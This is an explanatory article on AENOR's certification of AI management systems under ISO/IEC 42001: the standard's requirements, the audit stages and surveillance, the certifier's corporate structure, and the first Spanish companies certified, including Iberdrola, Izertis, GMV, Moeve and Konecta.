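# AENOR's ISO/IEC 42001 certification of AI management systems and the first organizations certified

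## What AENOR certifies and how the service began

AENOR is a Spanish certification company based in Madrid. Companies and public bodies hire it to audit them against published standards, and it certifies those that meet them. One of the newer standards it certifies against is ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which sets requirements for how an organization manages artificial intelligence. An organization's AI management system (AIMS; in Spanish *sistema de gestión de la inteligencia artificial*, SGIA) consists of the policies, roles, processes and records by which it governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. Under this standard, AENOR certifies the AIMS, not the AI models themselves. Each certificate lasts three years and covers a stated scope of activities, legal entities and sites.

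AENOR's AI service is recent, but the company began certifying quality management systems in 1989 and issued its first environmental certificates in 1994, according to its published history. In 2024 the group had turnover of €122.6 million and 1,052 staff, according to its non-financial report for that year, which includes an independent verification report by BDO. Nearly 78% of revenue came from conformity assessment, which means certification, inspection and testing.

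### Who writes, publishes, certifies and accredits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote ISO/IEC 42001 through their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, JTC 1/SC 42. ISO does not certify organizations, so the phrase "ISO-certified" does not identify the certifier.

The Asociación Española de Normalización (UNE) is Spain's member of both organizations. The Ministry of Industry and Energy recognized it as the national standards body in 1986 (UNE, *Informe de progreso Pacto Mundial 2021-2022*). UNE publishes the Spanish editions of international standards and sends Spanish experts to the committees that draft them. Its AI committee, with 136 experts from 58 organizations, worked on ISO/IEC 42001, according to UNE (2025).

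AENOR, a commercial company, is the certification body that sends the auditors and issues the certificate. The Entidad Nacional de Acreditación (ENAC), Spain's only national accreditation body, assesses certifiers such as AENOR, not their clients. Its accreditation formally confirms that a certification body is competent to certify against a given standard. UNE's *La revista de la normalización española* (2025) lists ENAC, UNE and the Spanish Metrology Centre, but not AENOR, as the three pillars of the country's quality infrastructure.

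UNE and AENOR were a single association until the end of 2016. A 2015 royal decree required a legal, functional and accounting separation between writing standards and assessing conformity with them. AENOR's *Normas y certificados para ganar competitividad* (2017) explains that on 1 January 2017 the association kept standardization under the name UNE, while certification, inspection, testing and training passed to a company called AENOR Internacional, S.A.U.

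The legal names have changed again since then, so different company names may appear on older AENOR documents and current certificates. Corporación Confidere's *Programa de Bonos Aenor 2025* (2025), a document for bond investors, describes the changes. In December 2022 the group bought Prysma Calidad y Medioambiente and its consultancy subsidiary. The purchase created an incompatibility under the ISO 17000 series, the standards that govern certifiers, presumably because a certification body may not also provide management system consultancy. To resolve this, AENOR Internacional took the name Corporación Confidere in November 2023 and became a holding company. Its certification business went to the former Prysma company, now AENOR Confía, S.A.U., and its training and consultancy went to a sister company, AENOR Conocimiento. The new structure has operated since January 2024. AENOR Confía is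 the company named on the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and "AENOR" is the group's brand.

These separations are legal more than economic. UNE owns all of Corporación Confidere, and through it owns the company that certifies against standards UNE publishes. AENOR Conocimiento sells services that prepare clients for management systems which, according to Corporación Confidere, an assessor can later evaluate. AENOR Confía has an impartiality committee, but in February 2025 its president was also a vice-president of UNE and of the holding company's board. The BSI group in Britain and AFNOR in France also publish standards and certify against them. This arrangement is not evidence that any particular audit was lenient, but it makes outside supervision important. According to the bond document, the group is audited yearly by ENAC or by the owners of the certification schemes it uses.

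ENAC supervises each certification scheme separately. On 1 January 2024, it reissued one of the group's accreditations in the name of AENOR Confía because the holder had changed. That accreditation, *Acreditación Nº 01/C-PR213* (2024), covers only the product certification activities listed in its technical annex. Describing AENOR as "accredited by ENAC" therefore does not by itself show that the accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001.

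### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO's management system standards share the same clause numbers, clause titles and core terms, so ISO/IEC 42001 looks familiar to anyone who has worked with ISO 9001 on quality or ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. The order of the requirements corresponds to the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organization decides what to do, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong before starting again. The table follows the contents list in UNE's *Tecnología de la información. Inteligencia artificial. Sistema de gestión* (2025), the official extract of the Spanish edition.

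| Clause | Stage of the cycle | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Plan | The organization's circumstances, the needs of interested parties, the scope of the AIMS |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | Management commitment, the AI policy, roles and responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Plan | AI risk assessment and treatment, AI system impact assessment, objectives, planning of changes |
| 7. Support | Do | Resources, competence, awareness, communication, documents |
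| 8. Operation | Do | Operational control; carrying out the risk assessments, risk treatment and impact assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Monitoring and measurement, internal audit, management review |
| 10. Improvement | Act | Continual improvement, nonconformities and corrective action |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to define a method for risk and impact assessment under clause 6, then apply it and keep the results under clause 8. Assessments must take place at planned intervals and whenever something significant changes. An organization with a well-written procedure but no completed assessments would satisfy only the first of these clauses.

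A risk assessment identifies what could prevent the organization from reaching its own AI objectives, estimates the likelihood and consequences, and compares the result with criteria the organization has set. An AI system impact assessment covers the possible consequences for individuals, groups and society of deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways.

For example, a company that ranks job applicants with a language model might record in its risk assessment that the supplier could change the model without notice, or that a discrimination claim could be expensive. Its impact assessment would cover which applicants might lose an interview because of an error, and whether they could find out or object. The company then has to take these findings into account in its risk assessment, so that it considers harm to applicants and harm to the business in the same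 decisions.

Once the organization knows its risks, it chooses controls, specific measures such as a procedure for impact assessments or a record of where training data came from. Annex A of the standard is a reference list of controls. The usual count is 38, under nine headings: AI policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. The list takes up about five pages in the Spanish edition, and Annex B adds about 32 pages of guidance on putting the controls into practice. Annex C contains possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D covers use of the AIMS in different sectors.

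Organizations do not have to apply every control in Annex A. They compare their chosen measures with the annex to check that they have not missed anything necessary, and they may add measures of their own. They then list the controls they apply or exclude, with reasons, in a statement of applicability. A firm that only buys finished AI tools could, for instance, justify excluding some controls on system development. The certificate refers to this statement, which can differ considerably between certified organizations. After the certificate itself, the statement is probably the most informative document for a customer or public buyer to request, because the certificate's scope identifies where the AIMS applies and the statement lists the measures it contains.

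ISO/IEC 42001 does not set performance levels for AI systems, such as a minimum accuracy, a maximum error rate or a numerical limit on bias. Its controls include documented verification and validation of AI systems, but the organization chooses the measures and the pass marks. The standard's introduction, which UNE reproduces, says it avoids specific guidance on management processes so that organizations can combine accepted frameworks, other standards and their own experience. It also says that an organization that meets the requirements can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability for its role in relation to AI systems.

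An organization could run a mediocre model and still hold a valid certificate, provided that it had assessed the model's risks and effects, decided by its own criteria that they were acceptable, assigned responsibility for the model and monitored it. Still, a company that must name a responsible person, record known problems and show an auditor what it did about them is better placed to manage those problems than one that has never looked for them. The auditor examines this management process, so a buyer who needs to know how often a system makes mistakes also needs test results.

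The standard applies to organizations of any size and type, public or private, whether they supply AI or only use it. AENOR's service page, *Artificial Intelligence Management*, recommends it particularly to organizations whose AI systems carry significant risks for business, society or individuals, including risks that arise only through misuse.

### AENOR's other AI certificates

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is one of several AI marks that AENOR sells, and their names are easy to confuse. AENOR's catalogue of technology services also includes "Commitment to responsible AI" and a certificate for organizations that build and govern AI with Microsoft's tools.

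AENOR's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Certification* describes the "Commitment" mark as a set of ten commitments, which the client can adapt, under a private specification that AENOR issued in 2025 (EP 40201:2025). AENOR markets the mark, especially to consumer-facing organizations, as a step towards later certification under ISO/IEC 42001. A private specification does not go through the international committees and national bodies that produce an ISO standard, and holding the mark does not show that a client meets ISO/IEC 42001.

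In its 2024 report, the group also announced that it was finishing a certificate for the ethical management of AI in particular use cases. The certificate draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and on ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report on ethical and societal concerns about AI. It covers a single use case, whereas AIMS certification covers an organization or part of one.

### When the service started

AENOR does not appear to have announced a launch date for the service. It could not have started before the standard was published, which was on 18 December 2023 according to AENOR's online shop, two weeks before AENOR Confía took over the certification business. The first publicized certificates came fourteen months later, on 17 February 2025, when Iberdrola España (2025) announced that two of its companies were the first to certify their AIMS with AENOR.

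The opening message of the 2024 report does not establish that AENOR issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2024. In it, the group's chief executive, Rafael García Meiro, wrote that AENOR was "already" certifying prominent companies to the standard. But BDO signed its verification of the report on 4 April 2025, after the Iberdrola announcement, so the message may well describe the position at the time of writing rather than in 2024.

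A better clue is the number SGIA-2024/0003 on the certificate that the technology consultancy Izertis obtained on 13 May 2025. AENOR's *Izertis se adelanta al futuro* (2025) publicized the certificate two weeks later. If 2024 is the year in which AENOR opened the file, then AENOR was taking applications for AIMS certification before the end of that year, and the Izertis file was perhaps the third. However, AENOR may number its files differently. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the service probably opened to clients during 2024 and had certified its first ones by mid-February 2025.

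### The Spanish editions

AENOR audited its first clients before a Spanish edition of the standard existed. UNE's draft translation appeared in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Spain's official gazette, on 12 March 2025, with 20 days for public comment. That was more than three weeks after the Iberdrola announcement, so AENOR must have audited those companies against the international text.

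UNE published the translation in April 2025 as UNE-ISO/IEC 42001, and its title page lists it as identical to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. A second edition, UNE-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, followed on 8 April 2026. The letters EN mark the text as a European standard as well as an international one, and its catalogue entry again lists it as identical to the 2023 original (UNE, 2026). It becomes a harmonised standard under EU law only if the EU also cites it in its Official Journal. Compliance creates a legal presumption of meeting the requirements the standard covers only after that citation.

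Certificates and brochures may use any of the three designations. The requirements are the same under each, so an organization that built its AIMS on the ISO text or the April 2025 translation does not need to rebuild it for the 2026 edition.

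## Preparing for the audit and combining it with security and privacy certification

An organization that wants the certificate first builds its AIMS and runs it long enough to produce records. AENOR then audits it in two stages, returns for a smaller audit in each of the next two years, and carries out a renewal audit in the third. ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 contains the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds rules specific to an AIMS. AENOR's deadlines and possible decisions are in its *Reglamento General de Certificación de Sistemas de Gestión* (2024).

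AENOR's rules follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 and contain nothing specific to AI. They allow AENOR to write particular rules for a given type of system, but it does not appear to have published any for AI. The best free guide to the AI-specific parts of the audit is NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). This checklist from India's accreditation body reproduces most of both ISO/IEC standards clause by clause. It shows what any certifier following those standards must do, but not what AENOR did in a particular audit.

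### What ISO/IEC 42006 added in July 2025

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 on 7 July 2025. The Iberdrola España and Izertis certificates are older than the final text, but that does not invalidate them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already required competent auditors and enough audit time, though each certifier had to work out what those meant for AI. Drafts were also circulating, and NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for AIMS* (2026) applied the draft until the final version appeared. AENOR may have used a draft too, though nothing public confirms it. Europe has not yet finished adopting the standard, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for public comment until 10 October 2026.

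The new standard sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. Each must also have completed ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, bias, data quality and every control in Annex A, as well as the client's technical field, such as language processing or image recognition.

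One year of AI experience seems a low requirement for auditors judging a complex system, so clients have reason to ask who is on the team. AENOR names the auditors in the audit plan and lets clients request information about them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also lets a client object to a team member for a valid reason. The team leader should normally have trained under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, experience of three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can replace that AIMS experience, so an information security specialist may be leading the AI audit.

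ISO's final draft of the standard, dated January 2025, bases audit time on the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes, rather than the whole workforce, and then adjusts for other factors. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises converting part-time AI work into full-time equivalents and warns that companies often forget to count legal or IT support staff and outside contractors. The certifier may divide the resulting time among its auditors but may not reduce the total.

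ENAC's *Criterios Generales de Acreditación de Entidades de Certificación* (2025) requires accredited certifiers to state the estimated audit time in their offer and to warn that it may change if stage 1 shows that the client's initial information was wrong. Understating headcount is therefore unlikely to make the audit cheaper, because the certifier will tend to revise the offer.

### Preparing the system and its evidence

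The application for certification must state the activities and sites to be certified, any outsourced processes, and any consultancy the client has received. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must identify the client's role, such as producer, provider or customer of AI, and ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The auditor can compare the proposed scope with contracts, organization charts and an inventory of AI systems. A scope that covers a chatbot but leaves out the team maintaining it is incomplete. Services outside the scope, such as a shared cloud platform, still belong in the risk assessment if the AI system depends on them.

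A gap analysis can help an organization find missing work before an auditor does, although neither AENOR's rules nor the two certification standards require one. The organization goes through ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause and records what it has and what it lacks. *Checklist interactivo del cumplimiento de la norma ISO 42001* (2025), published by LRQA, another certification company, includes a question on whether internal audits take place at planned intervals. Because a ticked box proves little, it is more useful to write down which record supports each answer, who owns it and when they last updated it. The auditor is likely to report any gap that remains open as a nonconformity.

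*How Long Does ISO 42001 Take*, by the compliance software vendor ISMS.online, describes risk and impact assessment as the phase where organizations new to the subject spend the most time, even if they know security risk management well. The auditor needs the method, the completed assessments and evidence that someone acted on the results. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the risk assessment reflects the client's actual activities and extends to the boundaries of the scope. A generic assessment copied across several systems would be a warning sign, as would an impact assessment that covers the company's legal costs but not the consequences for the people affected.

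The auditor looks for a record of each control that the statement of applicability lists as applied, and checks the reasons for exclusions against the facts. For example, a company that buys its language model from a supplier would struggle to justify excluding every supplier control. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to give the version of the statement it is based on. The earlier Izertis certificate, AENOR's *Certificado del Sistema de Gestión de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), refers in its scope to the statement in force on the date of issue. Anyone checking which controls that certificate covers would need the version from that date, since a later one may list different controls.

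The internal audit checks whether the AIMS meets the standard and the organization's own rules. In the management review, managers then consider the results and decide what to change. AENOR's auditors will look for an audit plan, findings, corrective actions and minutes that record decisions. If the internal audit found nothing in a new system, or if managers met before they had its results, AENOR's auditors have reason to look more closely.

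The organization may have its own staff or an outside auditor do the internal audit, but AENOR cannot do it for a client it is about to certify. AENOR offers a 21-hour course for internal auditors, with a simulated audit in which participants review documents, conduct interviews and write up nonconformities.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

Stage 1 tests whether the organization is ready. The audit team confirms the scope, examines the documentation, considers the relevant legal requirements, and checks whether internal audits and management reviews are planned and carried out. It also assesses how well the client understands the standard, so a manual written by a consultant will not help much if nobody on the staff can explain it. At LRQA, another certification body, the first visit usually takes two days, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. That visit includes a review with top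 management and discussion of the AI systems' impact and life cycle.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ask the client before the audit whether it will withhold any relevant confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how controls work. If the certifier decides it cannot audit the AIMS adequately without that material, the audit cannot take place until they agree on access. A client that relies on an outside model supplier should check early which documents its contract allows it to show.

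The certifier records problems found at stage 1 as areas of concern that could become nonconformities at stage 2. Serious problems can postpone or cancel stage 2. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written stage 1 report and a review of that report before stage 2 begins. AENOR's rules generally allow at most three months between the stages, which is enough time to fix a weak procedure but perhaps not to build up a monitoring history that the organization lacks.

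In stage 2, auditors test whether the management system works as the documents describe. They interview staff, observe activities and examine a sample of records. They might choose one AI system and follow it from its impact assessment through testing and approval to the latest complaints about it. This could reveal, for example, that a model went live a week before anyone signed the approval that the procedure requires before release. Because auditors work from samples, a clean report does not mean that they checked every system or decision, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the report to carry a disclaimer about sampling.

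Accounts of two of AENOR's first audits give some idea of what they cover. According to Iberdrola España, the audit team looked at technical implementation, the involvement of all staff, and information sessions and training for employees who use the tools daily. AENOR reported that its auditors at Izertis highlighted the technical ability of the people developing and managing AI systems, the commitment of those responsible for the AIMS, and the effort put into internal rules and procedures.

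These accounts come from press releases and contain only praise. They mostly concern competence, awareness and documentation, which clause 7 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers. Neither describes an impact assessment, a test result or a nonconformity. The auditors would have needed evidence on the other clauses too, but AENOR treats its audit reports as confidential, so outsiders cannot see how demanding the audit was on those clauses.

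### Nonconformities and the certification decision

Auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. They must not suggest its cause or solution, so the client has to work those out. If an auditor finds that nobody reassessed a chatbot after its supplier replaced the model, writing the missing assessment corrects that case. Corrective action would go further and make supplier notices trigger a reassessment automatically.

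AENOR gives the client 30 calendar days to submit a corrective action plan, and the client can request an extension before the deadline. The certifier can accept a plan for a minor nonconformity, but for a major one, which casts doubt on the system's ability to achieve its intended results, it needs evidence that the client has carried out the corrective action. If the certifier cannot verify the corrective action within six months of the end of stage 2, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to conduct another stage 2 before recommending certification.

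The people who carry out the audit must not be the ones who decide on the certificate. AENOR can grant it, grant it and schedule an extraordinary audit, or withhold it until an extraordinary audit gives satisfactory results. Its standard price does not include extraordinary audits unless the offer provides for them. A client has 15 calendar days to appeal, and AENOR's evaluation committee has 30 days from the appeal to resolve it. A second appeal goes to the certification commission. The original decision stays in force meanwhile.

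### Surveillance and renewal

AENOR carries out the first surveillance audit within a year of the end of the initial audit, and the second a year after the first. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the first year runs from the certification decision, so AENOR's deadline is normally a little earlier.

A surveillance audit is narrower than a full audit, but it must cover internal audits, management review, complaints, changes, progress on earlier nonconformities and the client's use of the certification mark. For an AIMS, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to adapt the programme to AI-related risks and to report the current version of the statement of applicability. Typical evidence would be monitoring results, updated assessments and records of model changes. If all the documents date from the month before the first certificate, the organization has probably stopped running the management system.

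AENOR's rules require a corrective action plan for every nonconformity after the initial audit, but only for major ones after a surveillance audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the client to analyse the causes and describe corrective action for every nonconformity after both types of audit. A client would be wise to do this even when AENOR doesn't require it, since the next auditor must review what it did.

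Certified clients must also tell AENOR promptly about changes affecting the scope and about incidents, including court or administrative proceedings, that cast doubt on the system's effectiveness. AENOR can suspend the certificate for persistent or serious failure or for refusal of a surveillance audit, and can withdraw it or reduce its scope if the client does not fix the problem in time. Outsiders can complain to AENOR after raising the matter with the certified company. AENOR may then order an extraordinary audit, but it can ask the complainant for a deposit to cover the cost, which would probably deter most individual customers.

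The renewal audit takes place at least three months before the certificate expires and covers the whole three-year record. The client must complete its corrective actions before the expiry date. If it misses that date, ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows the certifier to restore the certificate within six months of expiry, provided the outstanding work is complete. After that, the client needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

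### What security and privacy systems contribute

Because the standards share a clause structure, an organization with ISO/IEC 27001 certification can usually extend its existing procedures for document control, internal audit, management review and corrective action to AI. AENOR confirms that an AIMS can use processes and controls from other management systems. Information security controls such as access control, logging, incident response and supplier checks are good candidates for reuse. A privacy system under ISO/IEC 27701 can contribute records of personal data processing, retention rules and procedures for handling people's requests about their data.

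The assessments need more new work. Information security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, while privacy management concerns personal data. A chatbot could give a customer wrong advice about a refund without leaking anything, altering a stored record or misusing personal data, so the existing security and privacy systems might both miss the harm. The organization therefore needs an AI policy, an AI system impact assessment, criteria for testing the model, records of data quality and origin where relevant, and a statement of applicability based on the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. Its security statement of applicability covers a different list of controls and cannot replace this one.

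Under the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701, an organization needed a certified information security system before it could certify its privacy system (CADE's *ISO updates global privacy standard ISO 27701*). The new edition, which appeared on 14 October 2025 (DNV's *Revision of ISO/IEC 27701*), is a stand-alone standard that can be used without ISO/IEC 27001 or 27002 (BSI's *ISO/IEC 27701:2025*). An organization can now combine privacy and AI management without certifying its information security first, though it would have fewer ready-made controls for protecting the AI system.

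Spanish clients should check which edition of ISO/IEC 27701 their certificate covers. ENAC (2025) announced its first accreditation for privacy certification on 24 November 2025. The accreditation, granted to Bureau Veritas, was for UNE-ISO/IEC 27701:2021, the Spanish version of the earlier edition. A certificate to that edition still depends on the information security management system.

ISO/IEC 42006 allows combined documentation and audits if the AIMS and its connections to the other systems are clearly identifiable, the audit covers every AIMS requirement, and combining the visits does not reduce the quality of the audit. For example, one interview about supplier management can serve all three standards, but the report must still show what the auditors found for AI. A combined visit mainly avoids repeated meetings and duplicate document reviews. An organization with a valid security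 certificate must still provide the required AI evidence.

### A hypothetical example: adding a customer service chatbot

A hypothetical online furniture retailer has 300 employees, a security certificate, and a privacy certificate to the 2019 edition of the standard. It buys access to a language model for a chatbot that answers questions about orders and returns. Three employees work on the chatbot full time, and six supervisors each spend a third of their time checking its answers. For the audit time calculation, they count as five full-time equivalents, before adding any legal or IT support.

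The retailer could divide its documents as follows.

| Document or record | Status | Work needed for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Document control, internal audit and corrective action procedures | Reused | Add the AIMS to their scope |
| Access rights, logging and incident response | Reused and extended | Cover prompts, conversation logs and model settings |
| Supplier assessment and contract | Reused and extended | Require notice of model changes; limit the supplier's use of conversations |
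| Personal data records and retention periods | Reused and extended | Add customer conversations |
| Management review | Reused and extended | Add AI objectives, errors and complaints |
| AI policy and responsibilities | New | Name who can approve or switch off the chatbot |
| AI risk assessment | New | Keep the existing scoring scale if it suits AI risks |
| AI system impact assessment | New | Consider wrong advice, unequal service and access to a human |
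| Test plan and results | New | Set pass marks and repeat the tests after model changes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 statement of applicability | New | Justify each included or excluded control |

The retailer launches the chatbot in May 2027 so that it has several months of records by the autumn. At stage 2, an auditor picks a complaint from a customer who was told by the chatbot that a sofa could be returned after 60 days, when the limit was 30. The auditor asks for the conversation, the correction sent to the customer, the relevant part of the impact assessment and the results of any new test. The mistake alone is not necessarily a nonconformity, but there probably is one if the retailer's procedure requires a review of every incorrect refund answer and nobody did one.

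The table shows a possible cycle under AENOR's general rules. The preparation dates and the date of the decision are assumptions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June 2027 | Scope, gap analysis, assessments and statement of applicability; launch in May |
| July 2027 | Internal audit, followed by management review |
| 13 September 2027 | Stage 1 ends; stage 2 should normally follow by 13 December |
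| 22 October 2027 | Stage 2 ends and the retailer receives the findings |
| 21 November 2027 | Corrective action plan due |
| 10 December 2027 | AENOR grants a three-year certificate |
| By 22 October 2028 | First surveillance audit |
| October 2029 | Second surveillance audit, a year after the first |
| 10 August 2030 | Last day to tell AENOR that the retailer does not want to renew |
| By 10 September 2030 | Renewal audit |
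| 10 December 2030 | Certificate expires unless AENOR has renewed it |

The existing certificates keep their own dates. If the security certificate expires on 15 January 2029, its renewal audit is due by 15 October 2028, a week before the deadline for the chatbot's first surveillance audit. AENOR could cover both in one visit in early October, with a full review of the security system and a smaller check of the AIMS. The retailer would need to have both sets of records ready and allow enough time for the AI part.

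## The first certified organizations and what their certificates cover

By early December 2026, eight companies or business divisions had announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from AENOR. They belong to six groups, all based in Spain. Izertis and the technology group GMV have put their certificates online. The other certificates are known only from announcements, which are less precise about what AENOR certified. AENOR may also have clients that never publicized their certificates.

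### How to read a certificate

The two published certificates have the same layout. The table compares the Izertis document with GMV's, AENOR's *Artificial Intelligence Management System Certification* (2026).

| Item | Izertis | GMV |
|---|---|---|
| Number | SGIA-2024/0003 | SGIA-2026/0001 |
| Legal entity | Izertis, S.A. | GMV Soluciones Globales Internet, S.A.U. |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
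| Activities | Developing and deploying AI that uses machine learning, deep learning and large language models | Developing and deploying proprietary and third-party AI systems |
| Sites | Gijón and Madrid | Two in Tres Cantos (Madrid), one in Gilching (Germany) |
| Statement of applicability | The one in force on the date of issue | The one in force on the date of issue |
| First issued | 13 May 2025 | 8 January 2026 |
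| Expires | 13 May 2028 | 8 January 2029 |

The legal entity and sites named on a certificate deserve the closest reading, because a certificate usually covers only part of a corporate group. Izertis has more than 2,000 staff in offices across Europe and the Americas, according to AENOR, but its certificate covers one company at two Spanish addresses. A customer who contracts with another company in the group, or whose project team works from another office, cannot assume that AENOR audited that work.

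GMV's German site raises a similar problem. Its address line names GMV GmbH, a different company from the one AENOR certified. The certificate does not make clear whether it covers GMV GmbH's own AI projects or only the Spanish company's work at that address. A customer of the German company should ask GMV to confirm in writing which it covers.

Both descriptions of activities are broad, and neither names a product. They cover development and deployment, so they do not obviously include AI tools that a company's staff use for office work. GMV's "third-party" systems could be systems that other companies built or systems that GMV builds for them. In its press release, AENOR described the scope as AI in GMV's own products and in the solutions it implements for clients, which suggests that "third-party" refers to systems GMV builds for other companies.

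Both certificates give the date of the statement of applicability but not its version, although ISO/IEC 42006, which requires the version, was published six months before AENOR issued GMV's certificate. The date is enough to find the right document if the client keeps dated versions.

AENOR may suspend or withdraw a certificate before its expiry date. The search tool for certified companies on AENOR's website is therefore a better check of whether a certificate is still valid than a PDF on the client's site. The PDFs carry AENOR Confía's electronic signature, dated 14 May 2025 for Izertis and 16 January 2026 for GMV, so readers can check that the files are genuine and unaltered.

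The certificate numbers are poor evidence of when a client applied or how many certificates AENOR has issued. The 2024 in Izertis's number could be the year AENOR opened the file, but GMV's number makes that doubtful, because AENOR could hardly have opened a file, completed both audit stages and issued a certificate in the first eight days of January 2026.

### The clients in order

Iberdrola España announced the first two certified companies on 17 February 2025. One was Iberdrola Clientes, which had developed a generative AI tool called GregorIA to classify and analyse complaints received by public bodies. Staff used to analyse these documents by hand, but GregorIA sorts and summarises them within seconds. Iberdrola España wrongly wrote that the tool "was certified for its ability" to do this. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no standard for how accurately a tool must classify complaints.

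The other company, Iberdrola Energía España, obtained certification for AI models that support the energy management services it uses to produce and supply electricity. The energy management business already had ISO 9001 and ISO 27001 certificates, so it had procedures to build on. The announcement gives no further detail about the models. They might forecast demand, plan generation or help set prices, and the possible harm from an error would differ in each case.

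Izertis followed on 13 May 2025. It already held six other certifications, which AENOR listed in its press release:

- the high level of the Esquema Nacional de Seguridad, Spain's national security framework
- ISO 27001 for information security
- ISO 27701 for privacy
- ISO 20000-1 for IT service management
- ISO 14001 for environmental management
- ISO 9001 for quality

AENOR presented the ability to integrate these systems as a distinctive feature of ISO/IEC 42001, but did not say whether it had audited any of them together with the AIMS.

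Balidea, a technology company in Santiago de Compostela, received its certificate at a ceremony that AENOR publicized on 11 September 2025. AENOR's *Balidea, entre las compañías tecnológicas pioneras en España* (2025) describes the company's main AI work as developing virtual assistants that use large language models and let people operate digital tools by voice. Most of these projects are in healthcare, where Balidea has worked for more than twenty years. The certificate's exact scope matters because an assistant's mistakes can do more harm in healthcare than in routine office work. AENOR's announcement does not give the scope, the sites or the date of issue.

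Balidea said its innovation plan, which the regional government of Galicia funds through the Galician Innovation Agency's InnovaPeme programme, helped it obtain the certificate. Other small companies deterred by the cost of consultants and auditors may want to check for similar regional grants.

On 30 December, Iberdrola España (2025) announced a certificate for its Global Business Services division, the third part of the group to be certified. The certificate also covers GURIA, an assistant that handles emails and tickets in more than 40 corporate mailboxes in several countries. GURIA classifies messages, extracts information from attachments and writes replies, some from templates and some with generative AI. The division developed it under a governance framework from Iberdrola's IT department, which also took part in the audit. Iberdrola España expects this to make later certifications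 across the group easier. The announcement names a division rather than a legal entity, so the certificate itself is needed to know which companies and countries are covered.

GMV's certificate dates from 8 January 2026, but AENOR did not publicize it until 14 April. AENOR's *GMV obtiene la certificación ISO 42001:2024* (2026) attributes the certificate to GMV's Secure e-Solutions division and gives uQuery as an example of the division's work. uQuery uses machine learning and language processing to find information in large collections of unstructured text. TARTAGLIA, a health project intended to speed up clinical research and support diagnosis in complex cases, used it. The press release also describes GMV's AI projects in farming and space. The certificate covers these projects only if the certified company carries them out at the listed sites.

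The year 2024 in that press release's title is almost certainly a mistake. The certificate refers to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and UNE published its Spanish editions in 2025 and 2026. AENOR repeated 2024 several times in the text, including in a quotation from a GMV executive. A company citing the standard in a tender should copy the reference from the certificate.

The energy company Moeve appeared in AENOR's news list on 11 March 2026. Its certificate covers the design, development, deployment and use of an AI system that optimizes aviation fuel blending. Moeve described the certificate as a step towards using the technology at a biofuels plant under construction in Huelva and in its green hydrogen project in Andalusia. The announcement does not indicate that the certificate already covers these planned uses.

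The latest AENOR client to announce a certificate is Konecta, a Madrid company that runs customer service for other businesses. On 30 June 2026, Konecta (2026) linked its certificate to the governance model behind Kolibri, a platform on which AI agents automate complex processes. The company has 109,000 employees in 28 countries, but it did not state which entities, countries or sites AENOR certified. A bank or telephone company that outsources its customer service to Konecta should check whether the certificate covers the operation that handles its calls.

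The Iberdrola and Moeve announcements mostly concern particular systems, whereas the Izertis and GMV certificates each cover a whole line of work. A certificate for one internal tool provides little evidence about how the company manages its other AI. A broad scope is more useful to a customer commissioning a new project because the AI management system should apply to that project too. However, the auditors will have sampled only some of the earlier projects.

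### What the "first" claims depend on

All seven announcements except GMV's describe the organization as first or among the first to be certified. The dates marked "issued" come from certificates. The others are announcement dates, and the certificates may be weeks or months older, as GMV's was.

| Organization | Date | Scope or system | Claimed "first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberdrola Clientes | Announced 17 February 2025 | GregorIA complaint analysis | First companies to certify an AIMS with AENOR (shared claim) |
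| Iberdrola Energía España | Announced 17 February 2025 | Energy management models | Same shared claim |
| Izertis | Issued 13 May 2025 | Machine learning, deep learning and language model solutions | First technology consultancy to certify with AENOR |
| Balidea | Announced 11 September 2025 | Virtual assistants | One of the first in Spain's technology sector |
| Iberdrola Global Business Services | Announced 30 December 2025 | GURIA email and ticket assistant | First multinational in Spain to certify a global process |
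| GMV Soluciones Globales Internet | Issued 8 January 2026 | Proprietary and third-party AI systems | None |
| Moeve | Announced 11 March 2026 | Aviation fuel blending | First energy company to certify the whole life cycle of an industrial AI system |
| Konecta | Announced 30 June 2026 | Governance model behind Kolibri | Among the first in customer experience |

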